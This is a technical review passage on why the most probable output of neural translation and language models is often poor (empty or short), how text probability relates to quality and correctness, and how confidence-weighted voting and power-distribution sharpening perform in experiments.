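For Nepali and Sinhala, a thousand translations together covered less than 1% of the probability. The beam search output was usually too improbable to appear among them.

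Empty translations were rare too. Depending on the translation direction and the test set, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences usually had only one. Eikema and Aziz did not compute the exact modes, but they thought many were likely empty.

Eikema and Aziz also compared samples and beam search outputs with human translations on sentence length and on the frequencies of words, adjacent word pairs, and pairs that occur in the same order but not necessarily side by side. The samples were mostly close to the human translations on these measures. Beam search outputs were usually too short, and on nearly every measure of word use they resembled the training data least. Eikema and Aziz conclude that a short mode doesn't show that a model underestimates how long translations are.

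Having the right statistics doesn't make a sample a good translation. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, single samples scored 20.5 and beam search scored 34.9 on the English-to-German test set. About half of the beam search outputs were too improbable to appear in 1,000 samples, so a text with a tiny probability can still be a good choice.

The mode's low probability doesn't fully explain why it is bad. If the mode were an arbitrary pick from many likely translations, it would usually be a sensible one. Instead, in some tests it was the empty text for more than half of the sentences. When probability is spread thinly over many translations, a bad text needs little of it to come first, but that doesn't explain why the empty text has even that much. In the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that a model should be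 judged on its whole distribution, but looks for a specific cause of the bad modes.

*The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024), a position paper for the Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP, proposes an explanation for the spread and leaves it for others to test. Almost every context in the training data occurs only once, so a model can't learn what may follow it by counting. It has to pool contexts that look alike by giving them similar internal representations, and therefore similar next-token probabilities. Some of these contexts will not be equivalent. If a model pools "He painted the old" with "She looked at the colourful", it may give "sky" some probability after both.

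The probability lost to unsuitable tokens compounds over a whole text. If these tokens take 5% of the probability at every step, a good 40-token sentence keeps only 13% of the probability it should have. Eikema argues that this loss makes good modes unlikely, though not impossible, for new prompts, and makes the model more vulnerable to noise. On this view, the model spreads its probability over many texts partly as a side effect of generalising, and partly because there really are many ways to say something.

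### Errors that training barely penalises

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every training pair with an empty side, so their German–English model could not have learned to produce empty translations from noise of that kind. With a beam width of 512, the model still returned an empty translation for 52.5% of 200 test sentences. Beam search is not exact, but each empty output was more probable than every other complete translation the search found.

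Training did not remove the empty translations because doing so would barely reduce the loss. Training minimises the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human translation. In one version of the German–English model, this loss averaged 0.40 per token of the human translation, or 8.0 for a 20-token sentence. The empty translation had a probability of about 0.00013. Moving all of that probability to good translations, in proportion to their existing probabilities, would reduce the loss by only 0.00013, or about one part in 60,000.

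A model can therefore do very well on the training objective and still have an empty output as its mode. An error of 0.00013 changes the average length of samples by about a hundredth of a percent, which is far too little for Eikema and Aziz's comparisons to detect. So although their results show that the models capture translation well overall, small errors could still be the cause of bad modes.

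### How models learn when to stop

Shi and colleagues trace much of the problem to the end-of-sequence token. A softmax model computes the probability of each token by comparing a vector for the current position with a fixed vector for that token. The same end-of-sequence vector must fit well at the many positions where training translations of different lengths end. This keeps the token's probability from falling very low at the first position, where none of them end.

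To test this, they gave each length its own end token, so a 12-token translation ended with a token meaning "end after 12". The share of German–English outputs that were empty fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the probability of stopping immediately fell from about 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. They also exempted the new tokens from label smoothing, a training technique described below. This exemption can't explain most of the change, because turning off label smoothing while keeping a single end token still left 43.0% of outputs empty.

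Fixing the end token removed nearly all the empty translations but did not fully remove the bias towards short ones. The outputs were still only 74% as long as the human translations for German–English and 86% as long for English–German.

Shi and colleagues also found fewer empty outputs when the length of a translation was easier to predict. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely lengths that a model must choose between. They lowered it for English–German by discarding training pairs with unusual lengths:

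| Training data | Perplexity of translation length | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, all pairs | 27.4 | 42.5% |
| English–German, most common 75% of lengths | 12.4 | 20.0% |
| English–German, most common 50% of lengths | 6.9 | 1.0% |
| Japanese–Chinese, all pairs | 12.0 | 2.0% |

They take this as evidence that uncertainty about length leads the model to give probability to lengths it has never seen, including zero. But a translation with an unusual length is more likely to be faulty, so the filter probably removed noise too, and an improvement would also follow from Yoshida and colleagues' account. Length can't be the full explanation either. The second and fourth rows have nearly the same perplexity, but one has ten times the share of empty outputs.

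### Label smoothing and sparse outputs

Label smoothing discourages overconfidence by changing the training target. The target typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all the other tokens. Peters and Martins point out that Stahlberg and Byrne's first system used standard transformer settings, which include label smoothing.

In Shi and colleagues' German–English model, label smoothing slightly lowered the probability of stopping at the first step, which produces an empty translation, but it lowered the probability of good translations more. Without smoothing, a typical 20-token human translation had a probability of about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 7,600 for the empty one. With smoothing, the figures were 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 12,000, so the empty translation became more probable. At these average probabilities per token, the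 empty translation overtakes the human one at about 22 tokens without smoothing and 18 with it.

Peters and Martins varied both label smoothing and the output function. They counted how often the empty text was more probable than the beam search output:

| Direction | Softmax, no smoothing | Softmax, smoothing 0.1 | Entmax, no smoothing | Entmax, smoothing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 8.1% | 22.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
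| English to German | 13.0% | 30.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Japanese to English | 23.1% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| English to Japanese | 14.4% | 31.2% | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Romanian to English | 9.1% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| English to Romanian | 4.3% | 47.2% | 0.9% | 44.1% |

Entmax, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero, nearly eliminated the problem when there was no smoothing. Unsmoothed entmax also had a higher BLEU score than unsmoothed softmax in all six translation directions. Strong smoothing brought the problem back for some language pairs, although the results for three of the directions varied widely between training runs.

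Label smoothing also improved the models' calibration, meaning how closely their confidence in the most probable next token matched how often that token was correct. For German to English with softmax, the average calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.078, but the empty text was more probable than the beam search output almost three times as often as without label smoothing. This kind of calibration depends only on the most probable token at each step, while the probability of an empty translation depends on a very improbable token. A model can therefore be better calibrated on its most probable tokens and still give too much probability to its least probable ones.

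### Small losses at every token

In *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) studied a system that suggested chat replies and found that it favoured short ones even after training on billions of examples. They argue that the training method compares texts in the wrong way.

Take a correct long reply and an incorrect one-token reply to the same message. The model ranks them correctly if

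[log p(first correct token) − log p(wrong token)] + [sum of the later correct tokens' log-probabilities] > 0.

Training rewards the model for making the first bracket positive, but the reward for increasing it further soon becomes very small. The second bracket is always negative and tends to become more negative as the reply gets longer. Most training methods also use regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values and so prevents the model from making any probability very close to 1. The first bracket may therefore stay too small to offset the second.

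Sountsov and Sarawagi showed this with artificial data whose true mode was known. With probability 0.4, a sequence was a single 0. Otherwise, it was a longer sequence that started with 1. The most common longer sequence was all 1s, which had a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 at every length they tested, so it was always the true mode. Without regularisation, the model ranked the two correctly. With strong enough regularisation, it gave the single 0 a higher probability than the all-1s sequence, although it still gave 1 a higher probability than 0 as the first token. At a moderate setting, it made this mistake whenever the longer sequence had more than two tokens.

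This experiment shows that model error alone can turn a good mode into a bad one. Their evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. When the model's top reply differed from the one a person had written, the model gave the human reply a higher probability at the first token where they differed, but a lower probability overall, in 27% of these cases for Reddit comments and 21% for film subtitles. A perfect model would sometimes do this too, as in the earlier two-token example, where the more probable first token doesn't lead to the mode. "How are you?" has many good long replies, so each should be improbable.

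Sountsov and Sarawagi also trained a model that scored whole replies from a fixed list instead of building them token by token. When the human reply had more than eight tokens, the token-by-token model never ranked it among its top five, while the whole-reply model sometimes did. Both models were trained on the same conversations, so this suggests that the token-by-token model underestimated the probability of long replies. But the models differed in design, which may account for some of the gap.

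*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* describes a related error called label bias. Suppose a model translates the French "un hélicoptère" and gives "a" a probability of 0.7 and "an" 0.3. "Helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird" share the 0.7, while "autogyro" gets all of the 0.3, so "an autogyro" is the mode. If "an" should have had only 0.05, the model can't correct the mistake later, because the probabilities of everything that follows "an" must add up to 1. The model also can't correct too high a probability of ending a text, because nothing comes after the end.

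An error at the first step can therefore determine which output is most probable. In one example, the sentence to be translated says that British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing. The end-of-sequence token ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens, but the first three tokens of the correct translation were together less probable than the empty translation.

Researchers disagree about whether "label bias" is the right name. Sountsov and Sarawagi, and Eikema and Aziz, point out that the standard proof applies to models that can't see the whole input when they make a choice, and translation models can. *Correcting Length Bias* accepts this difference but argues that a model can still overestimate the probability of a bad beginning, especially if it has little training data. The paper's test gave mixed results. Widening the beam from 10 to 150 lowered the score of the Russian–English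 system trained on all the data by 2.4 BLEU points. The drop was 3.6 points with half the data but 1.9 with a tenth of it.

### Which evidence separates the explanations?

These explanations are compatible. The more widely probability is spread over good texts, the less a bad text needs to become the mode, and either noise or model error can give it that much. The evidence suggests that model error is the main cause of empty translations, while noise is at least part of the cause of copied text.

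| Observation | Noise in the data | Thin spread | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty outputs are common even without empty training examples | Does not explain it | Does not explain it alone | Explains it |
| Separate end tokens or entmax remove most empty outputs | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Copied training examples make copied outputs more common | Explains it | Does not explain it alone | Does not explain it |
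| Samples have about the right length | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent if the error is small |
| Longer texts have more empty modes | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The experiments with end tokens and entmax are the most informative because they changed the model but not the number of good translations each sentence has. If spreading probability over many good translations were enough to make the mode empty, these changes should not have helped so much.

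Output length does little to distinguish between the explanations. Longer texts have more good versions, so each version tends to get less probability, and less noise is needed to make a bad output the mode. Longer texts also have more tokens at which model error can slightly lower a good version's probability.

The same is true of how open-ended a task is. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied this directly by cutting off the ends of source sentences while leaving the translations complete. When they kept only 10% of a German sentence about methane bubbling out of lakes in Alaska, the input was just "Schon heute" ("already today"), and the model had to predict the full translation from that. The architecture, the number of parameters and the target sentences stayed the same.

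As they removed more of the source, beam search outputs got further from the correct length, and beam width had a larger effect. Greedy outputs became too long, wider beams produced ones that were too short, and repetition increased. Samples had almost none of these problems, even when the model saw very little of the source. All three explanations predict that a less constrained task will have worse modes and reasonable samples, so this controlled experiment confirms the pattern but does not identify its cause.

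One of Riley and Chiang's results counts against the simplest version of the spread explanation. Label smoothing also increases entropy, but it had very little effect on length bias or repetition in their models. So how the probability is spread seems to matter, not just how widely. This result need not conflict with the large effect of label smoothing on empty translations in Peters and Martins' experiments, because those experiments compared the probability of the empty text with that of the beam search output, whereas Riley and Chiang measured the outputs themselves. Beam search can miss an empty text that is more probable than anything it returns.

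The effects of instruction tuning are also hard to interpret, because it can change the noise, the spread and the errors at once. Alpaca and Guanaco had far fewer empty modes than LLaMA-7B, which fits the noise explanation, since their new training examples always had full replies. The remaining empty modes fit model error better, since the extra training, as with the story model, may not have fully replaced what the original model had learned about stopping. Alpaca's "no output" placeholder looks more like noise, since such a specific string is unlikely to be the mode for dozens of prompts unless it was in the training data.

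## Short of the mode, is more probable text better text?

A bad mode shows only that the single most probable output is bad. The model may still rank its other outputs sensibly, and in translation it often seems to. For example, in Eikema and Aziz's English-to-German test, beam search, which favours probable text, scored higher than single samples.

People's ratings of stories and news articles rise with the text's probability up to a point and then fall. For questions with right answers, probability predicts fairly well which questions a model gets right, but it is poor at picking out the right answer from several answers to the same question.

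### Human ratings of probable and improbable text

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality changes with probability. They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. The fixed length ruled out empty outputs and any advantage for short ones. They chose 100 continuations with widely varying probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

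Ratings rose with probability until the log-probability (natural log) reached −58.09, equivalent to 30 tokens with a probability of about 14% each. At higher probabilities they fell, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call the "likelihood trap". For one prompt, about a company's phone menu, a continuation full of garbled email addresses had a log-probability of −229, a sensible one had −86, and one that repeated the prompt had −23.

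Ordinary sampling rarely produces texts in the trap. For one prompt, 99.5% of samples were less probable than the turning point. But for some other prompts, nearly half were more probable, so no single cut-off suits every prompt. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favoured probable texts but rejected any more probable than the turning point. At the same level of diversity, raters preferred the output of temperature, top-k and top-p sampling. Zhang and colleagues think the fixed cut-off partly explains this.

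Two texts with the same total probability can also differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues paired texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with equally probable texts from plain sampling, and raters clearly preferred the low-temperature ones. This may be because sampling at a low temperature avoids very improbable tokens, which Cohen and Beck found in many of the poor outputs of beam search with wide beams.

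The turning point is approximate, because each point on the rating curve is an average over five texts and the raters often disagreed. Their agreement on which of two texts was better was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

In 2022, Meister and colleagues tested their hypothesis that good text has a surprisal close to the model's entropy. They used a GPT-2 model trained further on stories and a summarisation model trained on news articles. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. Eight decoding strategies, including greedy decoding, beam search and several kinds of sampling, each produced 200 texts per task, and five people rated each text.

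In the story task, the surprisals of the human-written texts and the best-rated model outputs clustered around the entropy. The worst-rated outputs tended to have much lower surprisals, meaning they were too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range. The pattern remained when Meister and colleagues divided surprisal by length, so the higher probability of short texts doesn't fully explain it.

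This experiment provides better evidence about text that is too probable than about text that is too improbable, because four of the eight strategies search for probable outputs and none deliberately produces improbable ones. Both studies also used models that are small by current standards. They measured how good a text seemed to readers, which may have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

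### Probability and correct answers

Zenn and Geiping studied correctness directly, using 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were post-trained models, which had been trained further to answer requests. They tested the models on up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks, covering mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following instructions (IFEval).

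Zenn and Geiping generated answers with eight decoding methods. Four change the next-token probabilities: low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p and a method that drops every token below a fixed probability. Beam search and best-of-N sampling search for the mode. The last two are forms of power sampling, which favours complete texts with high probability. They then compared probability with correctness at four levels.

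When a model answered each question in a benchmark once, always with the same decoding method, its more probable answers were usually correct more often. The link was strongest on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and weaker but mostly positive on the other benchmarks. On IFEval, however, base models' more probable answers were correct less often. The choice of decoding method made little difference.

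The link between probability and correctness was also stronger where the model was more accurate, so probability tends to be a better guide on tasks the model already does well. Across combinations of model, method and benchmark, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of the link (not between probability and correctness) was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

Some of the correlations between probability and correctness look stronger than they are. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by probability into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers, so even with a near-perfect correlation, many probable answers are wrong. Correlations across individual answers showed the same overall pattern but were less extreme.

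Someone using best-of-N sampling might increase N from 8 to 32 to get more probable answers. Changing a method's setting in one direction or the other nearly always made the answers more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No setting was best for every model and benchmark.

Zenn and Geiping compared sampling at a temperature of 0.25 with other methods at their best-performing settings. Many of these methods did better on some benchmarks, especially MATH500, but none did so reliably. Power sampling consistently found more probable answers, but they were not always more accurate. Methods that change only the next-token probabilities often gave less probable but more accurate answers.

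The abstract of Zenn and Geiping's paper on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more favourable to power sampling. It reports that power sampling often gives more probable and more accurate answers than the baseline does, while beam search and best-of-N often give answers that are more probable but less accurate.

Suppose a model answers one problem 32 times and gets it right 20 times. The correlation between probability and correctness over those 32 answers measures whether the correct ones tend to be more probable. Across questions, these correlations were spread evenly around zero, so the correct answers were less probable about as often as they were more probable. Only MATH500 had a clearly positive average correlation.

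The correlation was higher for questions that the model answered correctly more often. One likely reason is that a model that usually gets a question right gives most of its probability to correct answers, while a model that has learned a misconception may give one particular wrong answer a higher probability than the correct ones.

### Why probability can predict success without identifying the right answer

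A model's answers to easy questions tend to be both probable and correct, while its answers to hard questions tend to be improbable and wrong. Probability can therefore indicate which questions are easy without helping to choose between answers to the same question.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions that a model answers ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once. The confidence score is 1 for every answer to the first question and 0 for every answer to the second. If you pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random from all 20, the correct one has the higher score 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But if both answers are to the same question, their scores always tie, so choosing by confidence is no better than flipping a coin.

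Even perfect calibration would not solve this problem. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5%. If it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly but doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

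Zhang and colleagues' rating curve may have the same problem, because the texts they rated continued different prompts. Some prompts may have had continuations that were both more probable and better. Meister and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing each text with the entropy for its own prompt.

Answers to the same question can also differ in probability for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as wording and layout. Zhou and colleagues found that models were more certain about digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than about ordinary words, and more certain about the later parts of a word than about its first part. An answer with more equations may therefore have a higher average certainty than one that explains the same steps in words.

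### Do larger reasoning models show the same pattern?

Zenn and Geiping's largest models had about 8 billion parameters, and they limited answers to 3,072 tokens. They turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode because, in a separate test, the models often reached this limit before answering.

Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on two years of a high-school mathematics contest (AIME) and on GPQA. They averaged four measures of certainty over all the tokens in each response. The table shows how often each measure ranked a pair correctly, where 50% is chance:

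| Measure of certainty at each token | Correct and incorrect answers to the same question | Questions with higher and lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in log-probability between the 1st and 20th most probable tokens | 61.5% | 74.0% |
| Self-certainty, based on the average log-probability of the top 20 tokens | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| Negative entropy | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Log-probability of the most probable token | 52.8% | 65.9% |

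For all five models, every measure ranked questions better than it ranked answers to the same question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at ranking answers to the same question.

The choice of questions explains part of the difference. Only questions with both correct and incorrect answers can test whether a measure ranks answers correctly, so the middle column excludes questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. When Zhou and colleagues excluded them from the last column too, the first measure's score there fell from 74.0% to 66.6%.

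Combining answers from many questions can hide how much less accurately a measure ranks answers to the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 99% of the possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer came from different questions. The first measure ranked 79.9% of all such pairs correctly, but only 58.3% of those from the same question.

These results support Zenn and Geiping's distinction between questions and answers, although none of the four measures is the probability of the complete text. Their findings about decoding methods need more caution, because the study tests moderate increases in probability rather than the mode itself. Best-of-N with 32 samples usually falls well short of the mode for long answers, and they used only prompts with non-empty responses. Their beam search used length normalisation and found much longer outputs that were often less probable than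 the baseline's, so its poor accuracy isn't evidence that the most probable text is inaccurate.

Their test of repeated answers also covered a narrow range of probabilities. They sampled all 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25, which makes very improbable answers rare. Probability might be more useful for rejecting those.

### Choosing one answer from many

A program that chooses between several answers to the same question needs a score that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Knowing that the question is easy doesn't help it choose. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) proposed one such score, called self-certainty. It measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving every token the same probability, averaged over the answer. Unlike the probability of the text, it depends on the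 whole distribution at each step and not just on the token the model chose.

They drew 64 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and compared several ways of choosing a final answer:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response with an answer | 49.1% |
| Answer with the highest self-certainty | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 63.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty, best setting | 64.1% |
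| Vote weighted by self-certainty, strongest setting | 60.0% |

Choosing among the N answers by self-certainty was clearly better than choosing arbitrarily, but a majority vote, also called self-consistency, was better still. Combining the two helped slightly. The combined method ranks the answers by self-certainty and gives the answer at rank r a vote with weight (N − r + 1)ᵖ, so setting p to 0 gives an ordinary vote. The best value of p was 1.2 and the largest tried was 2. Setting p too high gave worse results than an ordinary vote.

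Choosing the text with the highest average log-probability per token worked less well. On another set of mathematics problems, this method's accuracy stopped improving or fell beyond 16 samples, while self-certainty's kept improving up to 64. Choosing by average log-probability also tended to favour responses that never gave an answer, often because they repeated themselves or stopped early. Bad modes have the same faults, so drawing more samples may just give the program more chances to find a response with them.

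*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same ordering with a model trained to state its confidence in words. With 16 answers to each question in a trivia benchmark, choosing the most confident answer gave an accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 78.59% for a majority vote and 79.05% for a vote weighted by confidence.

### Does weighting votes by confidence help?

Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes by probability often gave worse results than counting every vote equally. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a small benefit when they weighted each vote by the answer's probability, adjusted for length. Across four benchmarks and nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 0.8% relative to a majority vote, with ten answers per question.

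The two results may be compatible. For each model, Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned the strength of the weights on separate questions. Two of their four benchmarks were in mathematics, where Zenn and Geiping found the most useful signal. Even so, a correct answer had a higher length-adjusted probability than an incorrect answer to the same question only 59.0% of the time.

Asking the model whether its answer was right worked somewhat better. Taubenfeld and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the token 1, meaning "yes", and this ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. But *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports that the same kind of score was slightly worse than chance for Qwen3-1.7B on a difficult general-knowledge benchmark.

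With larger numbers of samples, weighting votes by each answer's average confidence makes little difference to accuracy. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 512 answers per question from reasoning models with up to 120 billion parameters. The weighting usually changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Discarding most of the answers had larger but less predictable effects. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens. On one mathematics contest, this raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%.

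*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight answers per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a majority vote. The weighted and unweighted votes had the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

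A confidence-weighted vote can fail even if the confidence scores rank the answers perfectly. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five responses have the same wrong answer. If the correct response has a weight of 2 and each wrong one has a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. Poor voting results therefore show that confidence is often too weak to change the outcome, though it may still contain useful information.

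### What confidence measures in a chain of reasoning

A high probability may reflect fluent writing more than sound reasoning. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, drew ten answers to each question and chose one by average log-probability, entropy or self-certainty. They then recomputed the scores after shuffling the reasoning steps, which left each sentence intact but broke the argument. On MATH-500, the answers chosen for Qwen3-8B were 95.6% accurate with either the original or the recomputed scores.

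The model gets nearly every question on that benchmark right, which leaves little room for a difference. On the harder GPQA questions, shuffling lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers from 52.0% to 44.4%. The scores seem to depend partly on how the steps fit together, but less than one might expect if they measured the quality of the reasoning.

A model's certainty near the end of a response is more useful for comparing answers than its certainty near the start. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty over the first few tokens was almost useless, while certainty over the last few was often better than the average over the whole response. With 256 responses per question, weighting votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7%. Accuracy improved for four of the five models.

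But confidence in the final answer can also mislead. Althoubi combined six signals into a score to predict whether an answer was correct. For Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability for the answer's tokens raised the score with thinking turned off but lowered it with thinking turned on. A reasoning model may already have reached a conclusion before it writes its answer, so the probability of those tokens mostly reflects how firmly it has settled on that conclusion. Whether the log-probability raises or lowers the score also depends on the other five signals, and turning thinking on did not reverse the direction for the 32-billion-parameter model.

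Confidence early in a response can also be used to estimate how hard the question is. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence over the first 1,000 tokens of each response and stopped drawing responses sooner when many had high early confidence. With ordinary majority voting, this used about 82% fewer tokens than drawing 256 responses to every question, and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.4%.

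## Does sharpening a model towards its mode improve its reasoning?

On MATH500, a model's more probable answers to a question were right somewhat more often than its less probable ones, so shifting probability towards the more probable answers should raise the model's score there. Researchers call this sharpening, and they have built several methods for it since late 2025. Most of these make a model more accurate when it answers each problem once, especially in mathematics. But they stop well short of the mode, and when one group tried to match the same target distribution more closely, one of their models wrote answers that were far too short.

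### Sharpening whole texts instead of single tokens

The usual target is the power distribution. It gives each complete output y the probability

π(y | x) = p(y | x)ᵅ / Σ p(y′ | x)ᵅ,

where the sum runs over all complete outputs y′ and the exponent α is at least 1. An exponent of 1 changes nothing. If one output is twice as probable as another, an exponent of 4 makes it 16 times as probable.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so separately for each next token and rescales the results to sum to 1 at every step. The power distribution rescales only once, over complete outputs.

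The earlier two-token example shows how much this matters. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally probable continuations, so each output starting with A has probability 0.06. B has two continuations, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the mode starts with B and has probability 0.36.

| Distribution | Mode | Other text starting with B | Ten texts starting with A |
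|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0% | 4.0% | 60.0% |
| Temperature 1/2 | 30.4% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 77.5% | 1.0% | 21.5% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 16.5% | 0.0% | 83.5% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Lowering the temperature makes the mode less common, but the power distribution favours B because it compares whole texts. As α grows, the mode's advantage over every other text grows without limit, so the power distribution concentrates on the mode, whereas low-temperature sampling concentrates on the greedy text.

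Computing the power distribution exactly requires summing over every possible output. Even sampling from it is hard in general (a later section covers the proof), so all the methods below are approximations.

### The model's own probability as a reward

Training a model on its own outputs often improves it, even though this adds no outside information. Huang and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of finding the model's most probable answer, which may be good even if the model rarely produces it. Computing a given answer's probability is quick, but they note that finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. They propose using each answer's log-probability as a reward, so that training moves the model towards its most probable answers.

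They analyse two ways to do this. The first draws N answers to each training prompt and trains the model to produce the most probable one. The second uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward. It maximises the average log-probability of the outputs under the original model, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the original. The exact solution is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so a β of 1/3 gives an exponent of 4. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches the mode.

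Either method does a computationally intensive search during training and stores the result in the model's parameters, so each later answer takes only one ordinary generation. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of 1/p, where p is the mode's probability. Their guarantees also assume that the network can represent the sharpened distribution, which may not be true.

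Training can stop before the model always produces the mode, because greedy decoding finds the mode once it has more than half of the probability. Every prefix of the mode then has more than half of the probability too, so the mode's next token is always the most probable.

None of this implies that the mode is a good answer, and Huang and colleagues call its usefulness a "tacit assumption". They support it with two findings. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks, and correct answers to mathematics problems had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. But the second comparison pools answers to different problems, which can exaggerate the link between probability and correctness.

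### When sharpening makes correct answers more likely

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the exact condition for a single question. Let P be the probability that a sample from the power distribution is correct. As α increases, P changes at the rate

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. Both averages use the current power distribution. A little more sharpening therefore helps if the correct answers are more probable on average, and hurts if they are less probable.

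Sharpening can make a model fail a question it usually gets right. Suppose the model can reach the correct answer through 60 solutions, each with a probability of 1%. One wrong solution has a probability of 10%, and 30 others, each with a different wrong answer, have 1% each. An ordinary sample is correct 60% of the time. With α = 2 this falls to 32%, and with α = 4 to 0.6%, because the power distribution weights each text by its own probability raised to the power α, and the correct answer's probability is split among 60 texts.

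In the limit of large α, the model always outputs its mode, so it answers a question correctly every time if the mode is correct and never if it isn't. Accuracy can also change direction as α increases, so moderate sharpening may help with a question that the model gets wrong under strong sharpening.

Xiao and colleagues tested exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 problems from MATH500. Accuracy was highest at 16 for one problem, was already perfect at 2 for another, and peaked somewhere in between for others. Using 2 for every problem lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points compared with using the best exponent for each one, and using 4 lowered it by 17. The test was small, but it suggests that no single exponent suits every problem, even within one benchmark.

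The formula also suggests that sharpening should help most reliably on MATH500, the only benchmark where Zenn and Geiping found a clearly positive average correlation between correctness and log-probability across answers to the same question.

### Sampling by proposing changes

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced the power distribution as a target for reasoning and sampled from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. It needs only the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so the sum over all outputs cancels. Their version works as follows:

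1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and write the rest again.
3. Accept or reject the new version according to a probability that depends on how probable the two versions are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 until the answer is complete.

The acceptance probability in step 3 is the smaller of 1 and

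[p(new)ᵅ × q(old)] / [p(old)ᵅ × q(new)],

where q is the probability of proposing one version starting from the other. The q terms correct for the fact that step 2 produces some texts more often than others.

In the two-token example, suppose that α is 4 and each proposal is a whole new text from the unmodified model. A move from a text starting with A (probability 0.06) to the mode (probability 0.36) has an acceptance ratio of (0.36/0.06)³ = 216, so the sampler always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move with a probability of 1/216. Over a long enough run, it spends 99.2% of its steps at the mode, which matches the mode's probability under the power distribution.

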